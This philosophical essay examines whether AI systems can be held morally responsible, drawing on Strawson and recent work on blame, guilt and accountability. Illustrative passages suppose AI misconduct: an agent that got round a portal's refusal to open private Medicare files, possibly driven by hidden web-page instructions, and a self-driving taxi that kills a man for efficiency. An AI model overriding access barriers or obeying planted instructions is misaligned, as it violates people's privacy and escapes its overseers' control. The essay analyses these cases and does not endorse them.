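A natural response to the problem of evil is to exempt agents who cannot understand a moral demand, but not those who understand it and do not care. This matters for machines because people often cite a system's indifference as proof that it is exempt. A system that understood what people were asking of it but was indifferent to them would be closer to Harris than to a two-year-old, at least as far as moral address is concerned.

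Resentment also does not require that the wrongdoer receive the message. Watson himself remarked in 1996 that people blame the dead. If blaming them can be fitting, the wrongdoer need only have been capable of understanding the demand when he acted. So the model that altered the letters would not be exempt because that conversation has ended or because the company has since withdrawn the model.

### Ordinary human capacities as the standard

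*Once More to the Limits of Evil* describes a general method of finding out what responsibility requires by examining the conditions under which resentment and related attitudes are fitting. There is a long record of which pleas people accept or reject for human beings, but no comparable record for machines, so philosophers have to extend the human conditions to them.

Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, argue that any responsible machine would be joining an existing moral community, so it should have to meet the standard that people already apply to one another. That standard requires three core capacities: to have reactive attitudes, to see other people's reactive attitudes as demands for a certain kind of treatment or regard, and to respond to those attitudes. An agent that lacks any one of these is exempt from responsibility. In Priya's case,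 the model would have to recognise her fury as a complaint about how it had treated her father's words, and not merely as information about her formatting preferences.

Smith and Vickers borrow an idea from Hieronymi's book on Strawson to settle how much of each capacity an agent needs. The relevant capacities are the statistically ordinary ones, meaning those that members of the actual moral community normally have. If human emotions were very different, people would expect different things of each other, and different individuals would be exempt. Smith and Vickers count empathy as statistically ordinary, so they think people should take the objective attitude toward a psychopath once they know that he is one, even if he has passed for normal until then.

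A machine is then responsible if the community is disposed to respond to it with reactive attitudes and it actually has the ordinary capacities. Resenting a coffee table does not make it responsible, because it lacks those capacities.

Their verdict depends on a distinction between weak and strong AI. In their usage, a weak AI successfully imitates human behaviour but has no will or inner life, while a strong AI behaves just like a normal agent and has an inner life. They conclude that a weak AI is never responsible, however convincingly it replies to an angry user. A strong AI with the right emotional capacities would be responsible, even though it is made of code.

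The conclusion about weak AI is less informative than it sounds, because weak AI has no will by definition. To apply it to the model that altered the letters, one must already know that the model is weak. Smith and Vickers thought in 2021 that strong AI neither existed nor was close, but that was a judgement about the technology and does not follow from their theory of responsibility, which specifies what a machine would need to be a proper object of resentment.

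Smith and Vickers consider the objection that weak AI systems may become so common that their capacities will be the statistical norm. They reply that it would still be wrong to blame a three-year-old for murder even if most of the world's population were three or younger. That is surely right, but it suggests that statistics matter less than the name of their theory implies. They have to decide who the full members of the community are before they can work out what is ordinary among them, and they start with human adults.

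Another objection is that nobody can tell a strong AI from a perfect imitation. Smith and Vickers answer that nobody can look inside a neighbour's mind either. For machines, they recommend a rule used by scientists who study octopuses: attribute a humanlike capacity only when nothing else would explain the behaviour. Language models are trained on countless human complaints and apologies, so there will nearly always be another explanation of why one responds to a complaint as a person would. Apparent remorse in an octopus would be much better evidence, because octopuses do not learn from human writing. Following the rule would keep people from resenting mere imitations, but it might also exempt language models from resentment indefinitely, including any that had the core capacities.

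One of the three capacities, the capacity to resent others, is also open to question. It is clear why the model would need to understand Priya's resentment and respond to it, but less clear why it would need to be able to resent her. Someone with no tendency to resentment, whether from long discipline or temperament, could still treat other people badly, and they could fittingly resent him for it. Smith and Vickers can reply that such a person still has the other reactive attitudes. A capacity for guilt is a more plausible requirement, and philosophers dispute it separately.

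### The objective attitude in all three senses of responsibility

Smith and Vickers treat responsibility as one thing. They therefore leave open the possibility that a machine is exempt from accountability, but its conduct is still attributable to it or people may still properly ask it for its reasons. On David Shoemaker's view, which Tollon follows, people may, for example, exempt a psychopath from accountability but still think badly of his character and expect him to give reasons for what he did.

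Tollon argues that AI systems are exempt in all three senses, and that the objective attitude toward them is therefore appropriate in each. He considers each sense together with its associated emotions.

Attributability goes with admiration and disdain, which respond to an agent's character as revealed by its cares and commitments. Tollon holds that existing AI systems do not care about anything, and that any values they stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them. Answerability goes with pride and regret, which respond to the quality of an agent's judgement. Tollon distinguishes explanations, which describe how a system arrived at its output, from justifications, which appeal to standards outside the system. He thinks AI systems can provide only explanations, and so exercise no judgement that could be good or bad.

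Holding someone accountable involves resentment, a kind of anger that inclines people to retaliate. Tollon would be annoyed if his phone failed just as he was buying running shoes at a discount, and his annoyance would be fitting because the phone frustrated his goal. But it would be absurd to take revenge on a phone. The anger in resentment is fitting only toward an agent that has given too little weight to someone's interests, and Tollon argues that existing AI systems cannot weigh interests. They also cannot take up the point of view of the person they have harmed, which they would have to do to appreciate the complaint.

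Tollon restricts these claims to the AI systems of May 2022, when his paper appeared. His argument about answerability is now the most outdated. When Priya complains, a current language model can respond that she asked for an exact copy, that the misspellings were her father's own, and that it had no good reason to overrule her. These are appeals to standards outside the system, so AI systems can now offer more than technical explanations. Tollon could reply that the model produces the words of a justification without judging anything. That may be correct, but it is a claim about what happens inside the model, whereas his original claim was about what a system can offer people who ask.

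Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, had already proposed that designers should give some machines a limited form of answerability, the capacity to recognise human demands for answers and respond accordingly. He worries that people lose touch with the world around them when devices act for reasons that nobody can discover. In one of his examples, an elderly woman asks her robotic assistant why the lights have dimmed, and it tells her that she sleeps better when night-time conditions begin at seven. This answer may be all she needs, since she wasn't asking for a description of the robot's neural network.

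Tigard also draws on McKenna's conversational model of blame, and thinks that a direct exchange with a device can be more satisfying than questioning its manufacturer. But he does not claim that this makes the device a moral agent. Human answerability involves reasons, excuses and justifications in a morally loaded sense, and he denies that machines can reproduce it. His proposal justifies Priya in asking the model why it changed the spelling, and gives engineers a reason to make sure she gets a useful answer, but it does not make her resentment fitting if the answer is bad.

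### Ill will without feeling

Some philosophers think AI systems can show good or ill will. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) begins with two taxi drivers. Travis, who is human, cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. He can't drive round him, stopping would delay him, and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal. It registers the same facts, infers that running the man over is most efficient, and does so.

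Travis is plainly ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber also shows a lack of good will, relying on a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder that explains caring in terms of intrinsic desires, that is, desires for something for its own sake. Their argument is roughly this:

1. An agent is blameworthy for its behaviour if the behaviour is explained by the agent's lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good.
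2. Tesber is the kind of system that can have intrinsic desires.
3. It lacks an intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
4. The lack of that desire explains why it ran the man over.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy for running him over.

Altehenger and colleagues support the claim about desires by going through four theories of what a desire is. On a simple functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and Tesber has such a disposition toward profit. On a second theory, a desire is a state whose function is to cause certain behaviour, and either design or learning can give a machine's states such functions. On Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory, to desire something intrinsically is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward, and many AI systems literally have such a learning system. Only the fourth theory, which identifies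 desires with dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure, casts doubt on whether Tesber has desires. Altehenger and colleagues say that even this theory does not rule out machine desires, because nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on.

The theory needs the step about explanation because an absence does not explain every outcome that the missing thing would have prevented. Crops may fail because the rain did not come, but not because aliens failed to bring eternal life to Earth. On this view, the lack of rain explains the failure because rain was a realistic possibility. A desire to avoid killing was also a realistic possibility for Tesber, since its engineers could have given it one or it could have learned one. A toddler or a dog could not easily have acquired such a sophisticated desire, so the theory does not obviously imply that toddlers and dogs are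 blameworthy.

A navigation program that learns to minimise delivery times might send lorries past a primary school at half past three. If its learning mechanism gives it intrinsic desires, this part of the argument implies that the program shows a lack of good will, partly because its developers could easily have included the children's safety among its goals. A dog would not show such a lack, partly because no one could have made it care about road safety. It is hard to believe that the quality of an agent's will depends so much on how easily the agent can be modified. Altehenger and colleagues can accept this result because the blame they have in mind is mild, but many readers will take the example as a reason to want a richer notion of caring than the reward theory provides.

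The blame is mild because their conclusion concerns only attributability. This blame consists of a negative moral evaluation, such as "ruthless", together with disapproval. They say explicitly that it does not involve anger, resentment or indignation, and it does not imply that Tesber deserves punishment or has to justify itself. If they are right, the exemption argument can no longer rely on its premise about ill will. Its conclusion still holds as long as AI systems cannot understand moral demands, and Tesber, as they describe it, gives no sign of understanding any.

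Altehenger and colleagues' real disagreement with Tollon is about attributability. Tollon denies that machines care about anything, while they think that caring or failing to care is just a matter of having or lacking certain desires. Tollon also argues that a machine's values come from its designers, but this point seems weaker. Travis would still be ruthless even if a terrible upbringing or neuroscientists tampering with his brain had made him so, though this might make it unfair to punish him.

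Antill's *Robots and reactive attitudes* (2024) comes closer to directly defending reactive attitudes toward machines. He argues that a functionally sophisticated AI system could be an appropriate object of attitudes such as love, and therefore of moral concern, even if it were not conscious. He is mainly concerned with possible future systems, but thinks the argument bears on disputes about present ones.

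The thought can be extended to resentment if a will is a structure of values, goals and beliefs. A manager's contempt for the cleaners consists largely of what he values, what he is willing to do to them for convenience, and what he believes they are owed. His staff learn of it from his conduct over months, without needing to know what it feels like to be him. If a machine had a similar structure, it would be arbitrary to deny that it had a will just because it felt nothing.

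But Antill's example of love is not enough to show that resentment toward an AI system can be fitting. Strawson allowed some kinds of love within the objective attitude, and parents love newborn babies whom it would be silly to resent. It can be proper to love a being, or to have moral concern for it, even if nobody can demand good will from it. Extending the example to resentment requires the further claim that the machine understands what people demand of it.

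### What changes with language models

Language models challenge the exemption argument most strongly at this point. Suppose a model corrects the spelling in four letters by Priya's father, and she writes that she asked for his words and got somebody else's. The model answers that it treated his spelling as a mistake, although the spelling was part of what she wanted to keep. It restores the four letters, and in the fifth it leaves a sentence with no verb as he wrote it, though she never mentioned grammar.

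The last detail matters most, because we wouldn't expect a system that merely matched an apology to a complaint to treat a missing verb like a misspelling. The model applied the point of her complaint to a new case, which is a large part of what people mean by understanding a criticism. Tesber could not do this, and philosophers' examples from before language models became common (tables, cars, phones) don't help much here.

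Priya could test the model's response by reproaching it for something it did not do. If it apologises just as readily, its earlier apology is weak evidence that it recognised a real mistake, since it may apologise whenever a user is displeased. She could also ask it a week later to transcribe another relative's letters. If it corrects the spelling again because it has no record of her complaint, the complaint changed its behaviour only within that one conversation. A person who behaved like that would seem to have a memory disorder. That would be a reason for patience, but not obviously a reason to say that he had never understood.

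*Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a forum post, is more sceptical. It suggests that before language models existed, anything that could give reasons could also be held responsible, so nobody had reason to separate the two abilities. Psychopaths are an earlier exception, if Shoemaker is right about them, but the general point is good. Reason-giving was a reliable sign of a responsible agent partly because only human beings could do it. A commenter on the post adds that language models cannot make amends or suffer penalties, and that they have no continuing existence as a coherent thing. The claim about amends is too strong, since the model restored the letters. Resentment also seems able to be fitting when its target cannot be penalised. The lack of a continuing existence is a more serious objection, because resentment is a response to somebody, and it is not obvious whether Priya's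 complaint concerns the model, this conversation with it, or the product the company sells under its name.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, also rejects the idea that a moral agent must be conscious, but still denies that existing systems are moral agents. Semler argues that language models have no mental states, whether one attributes them by interpreting behaviour or by looking for internal representations, and that they lack responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. If that is correct, the exemption argument holds without any assumption about consciousness. Semler's thesis dates from January 2025, however, and new systems could refute the claim about responsiveness by behaving differently. Altehenger and colleagues, who attribute desires to a self-driving taxi, would also dispute the claim about mental states.

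The premise about understanding is therefore no longer safe to assume. A cautious version might be that language models understand moral demands unreliably, or that nobody yet knows whether their handling of such demands amounts to understanding. Although neither version supports a blanket exemption, either would give Priya a reason to hesitate before treating the model as somebody who has slighted her.

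### Training and correction by design

Developers made the model by adjusting it until its answers satisfied them, and they may adjust it again if enough customers complain about altered transcripts. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whose argument Altehenger and colleagues discuss, think this kind of history makes robots unfit, by their very nature, to be held responsible. They compare robots to people whom someone has manipulated into having certain goals, since other agents designed the robots' character.

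The reply about Travis's ruthlessness applies here too, but only to attributability. Resentment may depend more on an agent's history, as Harris's case suggests. Still, people who learn about his childhood feel ambivalent rather than concluding that he was never the sort of being one could resent. A bad history seems to reduce accountability more often than it removes it.

Being correctable by technical means does not exempt an agent from resentment. If an employer could cure a clerk's dishonesty overnight with a drug, the clerk would still have lied yesterday, and the colleague he lied about could still fittingly resent it. The employer could use the drug instead of reproaching him, but the reproach would make as much sense as before.

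Training an AI system differs from raising a child, although adults train children too, and Strawson thought that parents' treatment of them shifts gradually from training to real participation. A parent who tells a child to apologise usually also explains why, and hopes that the child will eventually act on that reason without being told. A training run changes a model's internal settings without addressing the model. But when Priya explains what was wrong with the transcript, her explanation changes the later letters. Developers can thus treat a system as something to engineer while users treat the same system as a partner in argument, much as an analyst and a friend may take different attitudes toward the same patient.

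If developers reward a model for gracious replies to criticism, those replies are weaker evidence that it has grasped the criticism, just as a child's apology is weaker evidence of remorse when his mother is standing behind him. But the training alone does not show that the model has failed to grasp it. Better evidence would come from what the model does when no apology is called for and nobody seems to be checking.

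### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. If a human contractor had done this, people would want to know whether he had an excuse. Someone could offer the same excuses for the agent, and an investigator could look for the facts each one depends on.

"It didn't know" is a good plea if the agent followed an ordinary link and nothing indicated that the files were private, but a poor one if the portal had refused access and the agent then looked for a way round. "It was pushed" might apply if an outsider had hidden instructions in a web page and the agent carried them out as though they came from its user. An instruction from its own operator would be more like an employer's order, which excuses a contractor only up to a point. "It had no alternative" is hard to defend for almost any agent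 that can stop and report a problem. Even if the agent couldn't finish its task without the files, it could have left the task unfinished, just as a courier can leave a parcel undelivered rather than break a window.

Strawson also recognized a temporary exemption for someone who was not himself. A technical fault or corrupted instructions might count. But this plea presupposes that the agent has a settled character from which it departed, which may be hard to establish for a system whose conduct varies a good deal with its instructions and tools.

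Suppose none of these pleas succeeds, so the agent met a clear refusal, could have stopped, and got round the barrier because the files were useful to it. On the theory that Altehenger and colleagues defend, the intrusion would be attributable to the agent, provided that it had goals of its own and that a desire to respect people's privacy would have stopped it. Disapproval would then be fitting. Smith and Vickers would still exempt the agent from resentment unless it had the emotional capacities of an ordinary person.

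On Watson's account, whether resentment is fitting depends on whether the agent could have understood a complaint from someone with an interest in keeping the files private. Suppose the agent, if asked beforehand, would have said that one should not open other people's private files without permission. The same answer from a human contractor would make matters worse, because it would show that he knew better. The agent may have understood the demand and disregarded it, in which case it has something in common with a responsible wrongdoer. Or its failure to act on the answer may be evidence that the answer never expressed any understanding. Nobody seriously considers this second possibility for the contractor, because his ordinary life provides plenty of independent evidence that he knows what privacy is. For the agent, one would need to know whether it respects such limits in other situations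 and whether an objection from the people affected would have made it stop.

Parliament addressed its demands to OpenAI, not to the agent. This does not show that the agent was exempt, since a parliament would probably also question the hospital if a nurse had looked through private files. A nurse, though, can promise not to do it again, and keeping that promise is largely up to her. The agent could produce the same sentence on request, but it is in no position to make the promise, because OpenAI decides whether to retrain it, what access to give it and whether to run it at all.

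## Whether being held accountable requires the capacity for guilt

A nurse who had looked through strangers' files might feel guilty for weeks. The agent that opened the Medicare files may be unable to feel guilt, and Strawson would probably have seen this as a reason to exempt it. He exempted people with no moral sense, and he explained having one as being susceptible to self-reactive attitudes such as guilt.

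Philosophers give different reasons why guilt might matter to accountability. Some think that wrongdoers deserve to feel guilty, others that blame is an attempt to produce remorse, and others that accountability works only on someone who has something to lose. Someone who says there is no point in blaming a machine because it can't feel bad can have any of these reasons in mind. We should consider them separately, because a case that counts against one may not count against the others.

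### Deserved guilt

Many philosophers accept that someone is blameworthy if and only if it is appropriate to blame him, but they disagree about what "appropriate" means. Peter Graham and Pamela Hieronymi think resentment is appropriate when the thought it contains, that someone has shown ill will or disrespect, is correct. In Graham's example, Adam sees Sam being tortured. He cannot help Sam, but as Sam's agony increases, Adam smiles with delight. Adam has no control over the smile, yet Graham finds Sam's resentment entirely appropriate.

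Carlsson, in *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt*, objects that this leaves open whether we may express our blame. A reproach can hurt, and a correct belief about someone's ill will does not by itself justify hurting him. The hurt of a reproach is also not a reliable guide to what he deserves, since he may never hear it or may not care. Guilt, by contrast, always involves suffering ("if it doesn't hurt, it isn't guilt"), and the pain comes from recognising what one has done. Carlsson concludes that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty.

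One can turn this into an argument about machines:

1. An agent is blameworthy only if it deserves to feel guilty.
2. Nothing can deserve to feel guilty unless it is capable of feeling guilty.
3. A system without feelings is not capable of feeling guilty, because guilt hurts.
4. So a system without feelings is not blameworthy.

Carlsson's account supplies the first and third premises, but the second needs its own defence. People tell a shameless person that he ought to be ashamed, and they don't take it back when they learn that he can't feel shame. Clarke and Rawling, in *Reason to Feel Guilty*, argue that an agent who has a reason to feel guilty deserves to feel guilty. The reason is the fact that makes the agent blameworthy, for example that he freely did what he knew to be wrong, out of ill will. It is unclear whether such a fact can give an agent a reason to feel guilty if the agent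 could never feel anything, since a deaf man, for example, has no reason to listen for the doorbell.

Clarke, in *Moral Responsibility, Guilt, and Retributivism* (2016), also holds that the blameworthy deserve to feel guilty, and that there is some justice in their doing so. But he thinks they deserve to feel guilty because they are blameworthy, whereas Carlsson thinks being blameworthy consists in deserving to feel guilty. If there were independent grounds for thinking a machine blameworthy, a follower of Clarke could resist the argument by saying that the machine deserved a feeling it was unable to have. Carlsson's account rules out this reply because it allows no such grounds.

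Portmore, in *Deserving to Suffer*, thinks that wrongdoers owe guilt to the people they have wronged. They owe it to those people to hold themselves accountable, show them proper regard and appreciate how serious the wrong was, and he argues that they can do these things only by feeling guilty. But people can still owe money after they become unable to pay it, so on this view too an inability to feel guilty may not settle whether someone can be held accountable. It's also not obvious that only guilt can give victims what they are owed. Suppose a carer forgets an old man's insulin while she is taking medication that flattens her emotions. She tells his family exactly what happened, sits with him in hospital and changes how she keeps her records, but feels no guilt. She seems to have shown him considerable regard, and she is certainly accountable, although she does normally have the capacity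 for guilt.

*Moral Responsibility as Guiltworthiness* also defends a guilt-based account, but it observes that recent work usually mentions guilt, if at all, as an effect of being blamed or a reliable sign of responsibility. If guilt is only a sign, a machine without it could still be responsible, just as someone can have flu without a fever.

### Blame that seeks remorse

Coleen Macnamara, whom Gogoshin quotes in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), treats resentment as a form of communication. The wrongdoer takes up the message by feeling guilt and expressing it through amends, so only an agent that can do this is eligible for blame. Miranda Fricker similarly thinks that, in the central case, the person who blames tries to make the wrongdoer feel remorse so that the two see the wrong more similarly. On either view, blaming a system that cannot feel remorse cannot produce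 the intended response.

It is less clear why the right response must include a feeling. Suppose a colleague borrows your umbrella without asking and leaves it on a bus. When you complain, he agrees that he was wrong, buys you a better umbrella and never borrows anything again. Even if he felt no guilt, you would not think your complaint had failed. But if he had run over your daughter while looking at his phone, then admitted it, paid the damages and given up driving, all without guilt, his lack of feeling would be a further injury to you.

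Remorse seems to matter more as the wrong gets worse, probably because it is hard to believe that someone untroubled by a terrible act understands how terrible it was. If so, the argument from remorse gives a weak reason to exempt a machine that altered someone's spelling and a much stronger reason to exempt one that killed someone. This is awkward for anyone who hopes machines could answer for the gravest harms they cause.

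### Something at stake

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, reject a common explanation of why nobody can be responsible for what an autonomous system does, which is that nobody fully understands or controls it. People do not fully understand or control themselves either, yet they still hold one another responsible. Some experiments suggest that national flags flashed too briefly to notice can shift people's votes, though researchers dispute how far such findings hold up, and people often make up reasons for what they did without realising it.

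Vallor and Vierkant justify holding people accountable by its effects over time. Following Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, they regard responsible agency as a skill that people maintain partly through one another's reactions. A doctor who misses a diagnosis and leaves her patient permanently disabled may never find out why she missed it, but the patient's pained sense of betrayal can make her check her guesses with a colleague more often. It can do so because she may feel guilt and shame, and may lose her confidence, reputation and professional status.

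Vallor and Vierkant call this exposure "vulnerability", and think that holding people accountable depends on it. If a machine makes the same mistake, the patient cannot make it feel anything. If a large team built and monitors the machine, she may not find anyone there who is properly exposed to her reaction either. But suppose a single doctor had invented, built and deployed it. That doctor would understand why it went wrong no better than the team does, and would still plainly have to answer to the patient. So the lack of knowledge can't be what makes the team's case so difficult.

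This argument supports a broader requirement than guilt. A doctor who never felt guilty would still have a career to lose. Could a machine have a stake of some other kind? Christian List has suggested that assets or insurance might stand behind an AI system, so that the system or its legal representatives could pay compensation. That would help the victim, but the loss would fall on whoever had put up the money. A developer can also withdraw a system and so prevent it from reaching its goals. That still gives the system nothing to lose unless it matters to the system whether it reaches them. A chess program has the goal of winning, and nobody wrongs or punishes it by switching it off in the middle of a game. (Whether an unfelt equivalent of guilt could supply the missing concern is a separate question.)

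### The psychopath who understands the rebuke

Psychopaths provide a human test case for whether being held accountable requires the capacity for guilt. Suppose Colin persuades his widowed aunt to lend him her savings and spends them on a boat. When she tells him that he has cheated her, he understands her. He could explain to a stranger why she is hurt, and he correctly predicts how his cousins will react. But he feels no remorse and never has. Philosophers dispute how much real psychopaths know about right and wrong, so we will assume that Colin understands what his aunt is demanding.

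David Shoemaker would exempt Colin from accountability because he thinks accountability depends on a capacity for regard for others, which Colin lacks. Matthew Talbert thinks people can properly blame someone like Colin. He sees blame as a protest meant "largely for the protester and for his fellow sufferers" (quoted in Altehenger and Menges), so the aunt's protest need not move Colin. Carlsson replies that this gives the aunt a reason to express blame but does not show that Colin is blameworthy.

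Carlsson is right about that, but a defender of Talbert can reply that Colin treated his aunt's security as worth less than a boat, and that his inability to feel bad about it doesn't make the act less contemptuous. Exempting him would also have the odd result that a man could escape accountability by being remorseless enough. Shoemaker can answer that people may still despise Colin's character, demand the money back and keep him away from their relatives. The family could therefore still get much of what it wants from Colin if he were exempt.

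If Colin nevertheless seems accountable, that helps the case for machine accountability by casting doubt on the second premise of the argument from desert, since he seems to deserve to feel guilty although he can't. It also suggests that blame can be appropriate even when it can't produce remorse. But it does little against the argument from vulnerability, because Colin would mind going to prison or being poor. Vallor and Vierkant might say that even this is not enough, since they want reactions that make the agent more responsible, and fear of prison may only make Colin more careful. Still, other people's reactions can make his life go worse, and no one can say with confidence that this is true of a language model. The model that transcribed Priya's letters does have one advantage over Colin, which is that it changed what it did once she explained her complaint, while he will probably borrow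 from someone else.

### Reliable behaviour without guilt

Gogoshin argues that accountability, as people actually practise it, requires much less than guilt. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A responsible agent is a fitting target of the practices by which people hold one another responsible.
2. Those practices respond to behaviour, because people cannot observe one another's motives.
3. They also regulate behaviour, by attaching pain to wrongdoing and pleasure to doing right.
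4. So the capacity they require is the capacity to behave reliably in line with moral norms.
5. Some robots could have that capacity, provided that engineers can program moral norms or machines can learn them.
6. So some robots could be responsible agents.

In one of Gogoshin's examples, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar for the end of the match. The friend's resentment gives him a reason to apologise and to keep his promises in future. That reason may be only that he dislikes being resented. Other people usually can't tell whether he has come to care about promises as such, and they rarely ask as long as he turns up. People need this sensitivity to disapproval to learn to comply. A robot could come to comply in another way, so Gogoshin does not count its insensitivity against it.

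People judge motives from behaviour, but that doesn't mean they judge only the behaviour. A doctor likewise uses a rash to diagnose measles, the disease that causes it. Suppose a man helps a friend move house, and the friend later learns that he came only to look through the friend's bank statements. The friend would no longer be grateful, even though every box had reached the van.

Gogoshin also says that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsible agency, even though people treat them as responsible. It follows that a man who would be accountable for breaking one promise is not accountable if he breaks them all. Similarly, a robot would count as responsible while it behaved well, but would lose that status once it behaved badly enough to give people regular cause for complaint, which is when they would most want to hold it accountable.

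Vallor and Vierkant reject the argument because responsibility practices aim to develop moral agents as well as good behaviour. They borrow a comparison with an asteroid, which does not become a responsible agent when somebody steers it away from the Earth. The comparison works well for a machine whose designers simply adjust its outputs, but less well for one that can apply the point of a complaint to a new case, which an asteroid cannot do. The objection depends on whether machines understand moral reasons, and a machine could conceivably do that without being able to feel guilty.

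Gogoshin concedes that foreseeable robots cannot feel guilt, and so cannot be forgiven, and that people would probably find a mere performance of sorrow unsatisfying. She points out that people already face this problem with some human wrongdoers, such as those struggling with addiction or mental disorder. She proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that give the wronged some recourse and help wrongdoers meet their obligations or act in their place. Such institutions would be worth having, but insofar as they act in the wrongdoer's place, they make up for the lack of an accountable agent without making the wrongdoer accountable.

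### What blaming a machine could still do

Altehenger and Menges ask whether blaming AI systems would have a point, leaving aside whether the systems are blameworthy. They go through the functions that blame serves among people and consider which of these it would still serve if directed at AI systems.

They think blaming an AI system would not serve the retributive function of blame. Retribution means giving the guilty the harm they deserve, and blame can hardly harm a system that feels no pain and has no general desire to avoid blame. They don't regret this loss, since they doubt that harming the guilty is good in itself.

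Blame could change an AI system's behaviour even if the system cannot feel guilt. A human supervisor might review people's complaints about the system and change its priorities, or the system might learn from the complaints directly. Machines could respond to blame better than people in one respect, because people often fail to do what they know they should, or react to blame by blaming somebody else.

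Blame also starts conversations about right and wrong. When they wrote the paper, Altehenger and Menges doubted that anyone could have such a conversation with an AI system. Language models have since weakened the case for that doubt. But they also argue that the wrongdoer doesn't have to take part. People still discuss what American slaveholders and German Nazis did, and this helps the living respond to moral reasons even though the wrongdoers are dead. In the same way, people could discuss a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its customers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians.

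Pedestrians could also protest against that car, and so make clear that their safety matters, whether or not the car understands them. Protest is closely related to what philosophers call the signalling function. Someone who objects angrily to a racist joke tells the victim that he is on her side and shows everyone present what he stands for. He could do the same by objecting to a robot waiter that served white customers first.

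Finally, blame helps people to manage relationships. If a butler became careless about drawing up the staff plan, the employer might take the task away. If an AI system with the same task began to prioritize hunting for bargains online, its users could similarly stop relying on it. Altehenger and Menges compare this to withdrawing trust from a ferry company after an accident.

Some philosophers conclude that there is a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, meaning a reason that other considerations can outweigh, such as the risk of letting the designers off too easily. They add that this reason may hold even if no AI system is ever blameworthy. Blaming an innocent person is unfair largely because it hurts them, and this objection doesn't apply to a machine if blame can't hurt it. Vallor and Vierkant instead argue that machines can't take part in moral accountability because blame can't hurt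 them.

Blame can most easily keep the functions that serve the people who blame and the people who hear them. The example of slaveholders does not quite show that the target is dispensable, because slaveholders were accountable human beings when they acted. A protest against the car may do some good by getting people to take the danger seriously, as a protest about a dangerous road junction does. Unlike the junction, the car has priorities to object to. But if the protest only gets people to take the danger seriously, then the car is just prompting them to hold one another to a standard of road safety.

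### Efficacy, retraining and maintenance

These replies resemble a defence of blame that Strawson found inadequate in 1962, which justifies blame by its influence on behaviour. He imagined an opponent objecting that this influence was "not even the right sort of basis" for the practice as people understand it. He reached a similar view himself, because talk of policy and control belongs to the objective attitude and leaves out the feelings that blame expresses. He wrote that our practices "do not merely exploit our natures, they express them."

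The objection applies most directly to Gogoshin, who acknowledges that blame expresses attitudes but makes the regulation of behaviour her test of who is responsible. It applies only in part to Altehenger and Menges, since protest and signals of solidarity do express what people care about. But Strawson also thought that we cannot understand how blame achieves its effects if we forget that it expresses attitudes. For example, an angry outburst can signal something to observers because it is hard to fake. If people began to scold cars because they had read that this reassures pedestrians, it would become less reassuring.

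Strawson allowed that people might have good reason to drop or change a practice of condemnation if their beliefs about its usefulness turned out to be false. But he argued that usefulness cannot be the whole basis of blame, so the fact that complaints improve a machine doesn't show that anyone has held it accountable.

Suppose a council's chatbot gives Nadia the wrong deadline for appealing against a decision on her son's school place, so she misses the real one. She complains, and the company that supplies the chatbot retrains the model on her message and several thousand others. The new version gives the right date. Has anyone held the model accountable, or has the company just repaired it?

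If an engineer reads Nadia's complaint and decides what to change, Nadia has addressed the engineer, and retraining the model is maintenance. It is less obvious whether the model is being held accountable if it learns from complaints that nobody reviews. But a reproach is supposed to give the wrongdoer a reason to change, which the wrongdoer can dispute. A training process that simply reduces complaints will respond to unjustified complaints as readily as to justified ones. If thousands of parents complained because the chatbot had correctly told them they had missed a deadline, the process could teach it to be vague about deadlines. A clerk who became vague for that reason would have learned to avoid trouble, and nobody would say that the parents had held him accountable.

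Retraining could come closer to accountability if the model first considered whether each complaint was justified, could reject the unjustified ones and give its reasons, and changed its later conduct because of the content of the justified ones. None of this requires guilt, and some of it can already happen within a single conversation, as it did when Priya explained what was wrong with the transcript. The model would still have nothing at stake, so such retraining would not satisfy Vallor and Vierkant. But it would differ from maintenance in the respect that mattered to Strawson, because the person complaining would be reasoning with the model as well as adjusting it.

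### An apology without sorrow

The chatbot can admit its mistake and help to fix it without feeling sorry. Suppose it tells Nadia that it gave her the wrong date, that she had no reason to doubt it, and that the council may accept a late appeal. It then drafts the request and attaches a record of their earlier exchange. She now has evidence that the mistake was not hers, which may matter to the appeal panel and to her husband, who thinks she misread the letter.

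Vallor and Vierkant give a human example in which guilt is also irrelevant. A woman lends her car to a friend, who parks it safely, and a passing car scrapes it. The friend has done nothing wrong, but still owes her an explanation and some help with the police report. They also note that the victim of a harm may care less about explanations than about a sincere apology, a remedy or reform. Nadia's chatbot can help with the remedy. Reform depends mostly on the company, and it is hard to see how the chatbot's apology could be sincere if "I'm sorry" is supposed to report a feeling.

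Being held accountable need not always require the capacity for guilt. Strawson described asking for forgiveness as admitting to an attitude and disowning it. If a chatbot gave someone the wrong date because it put a quick answer ahead of a correct one, it could admit to that priority and disown it without claiming to feel anything. If it gave the wrong date only because its records were wrong, it would have no attitude to disown, and admitting the error would be more honest than asking for forgiveness.

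The apology would also have a limit that human apologies share. *Philosopher analyzes guilt and blame in new research* (2022) reports Clarke's later argument that someone who is blameworthy for an action remains so for ever, whether or not he apologises. If he is right, even a heartfelt apology leaves the wrongdoer as blameworthy as before, and its value must lie in what it does for the people involved.

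A polished apology may satisfy people too easily. Nadia may feel that somebody has dealt with her complaint and never take it to the council, where staff could find out how many other parents received the wrong date.

Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline employee who may be truly sorry but can do almost nothing for stranded passengers except point them to an app. The chatbot can help them but is not sorry. Nadia might reasonably prefer the chatbot when the harm is a missed deadline. But if it had given her the wrong dose of a medicine and her son had died, she would want to face someone who felt deep guilt about it.

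## Standing to blame, and whether accountability must run both ways

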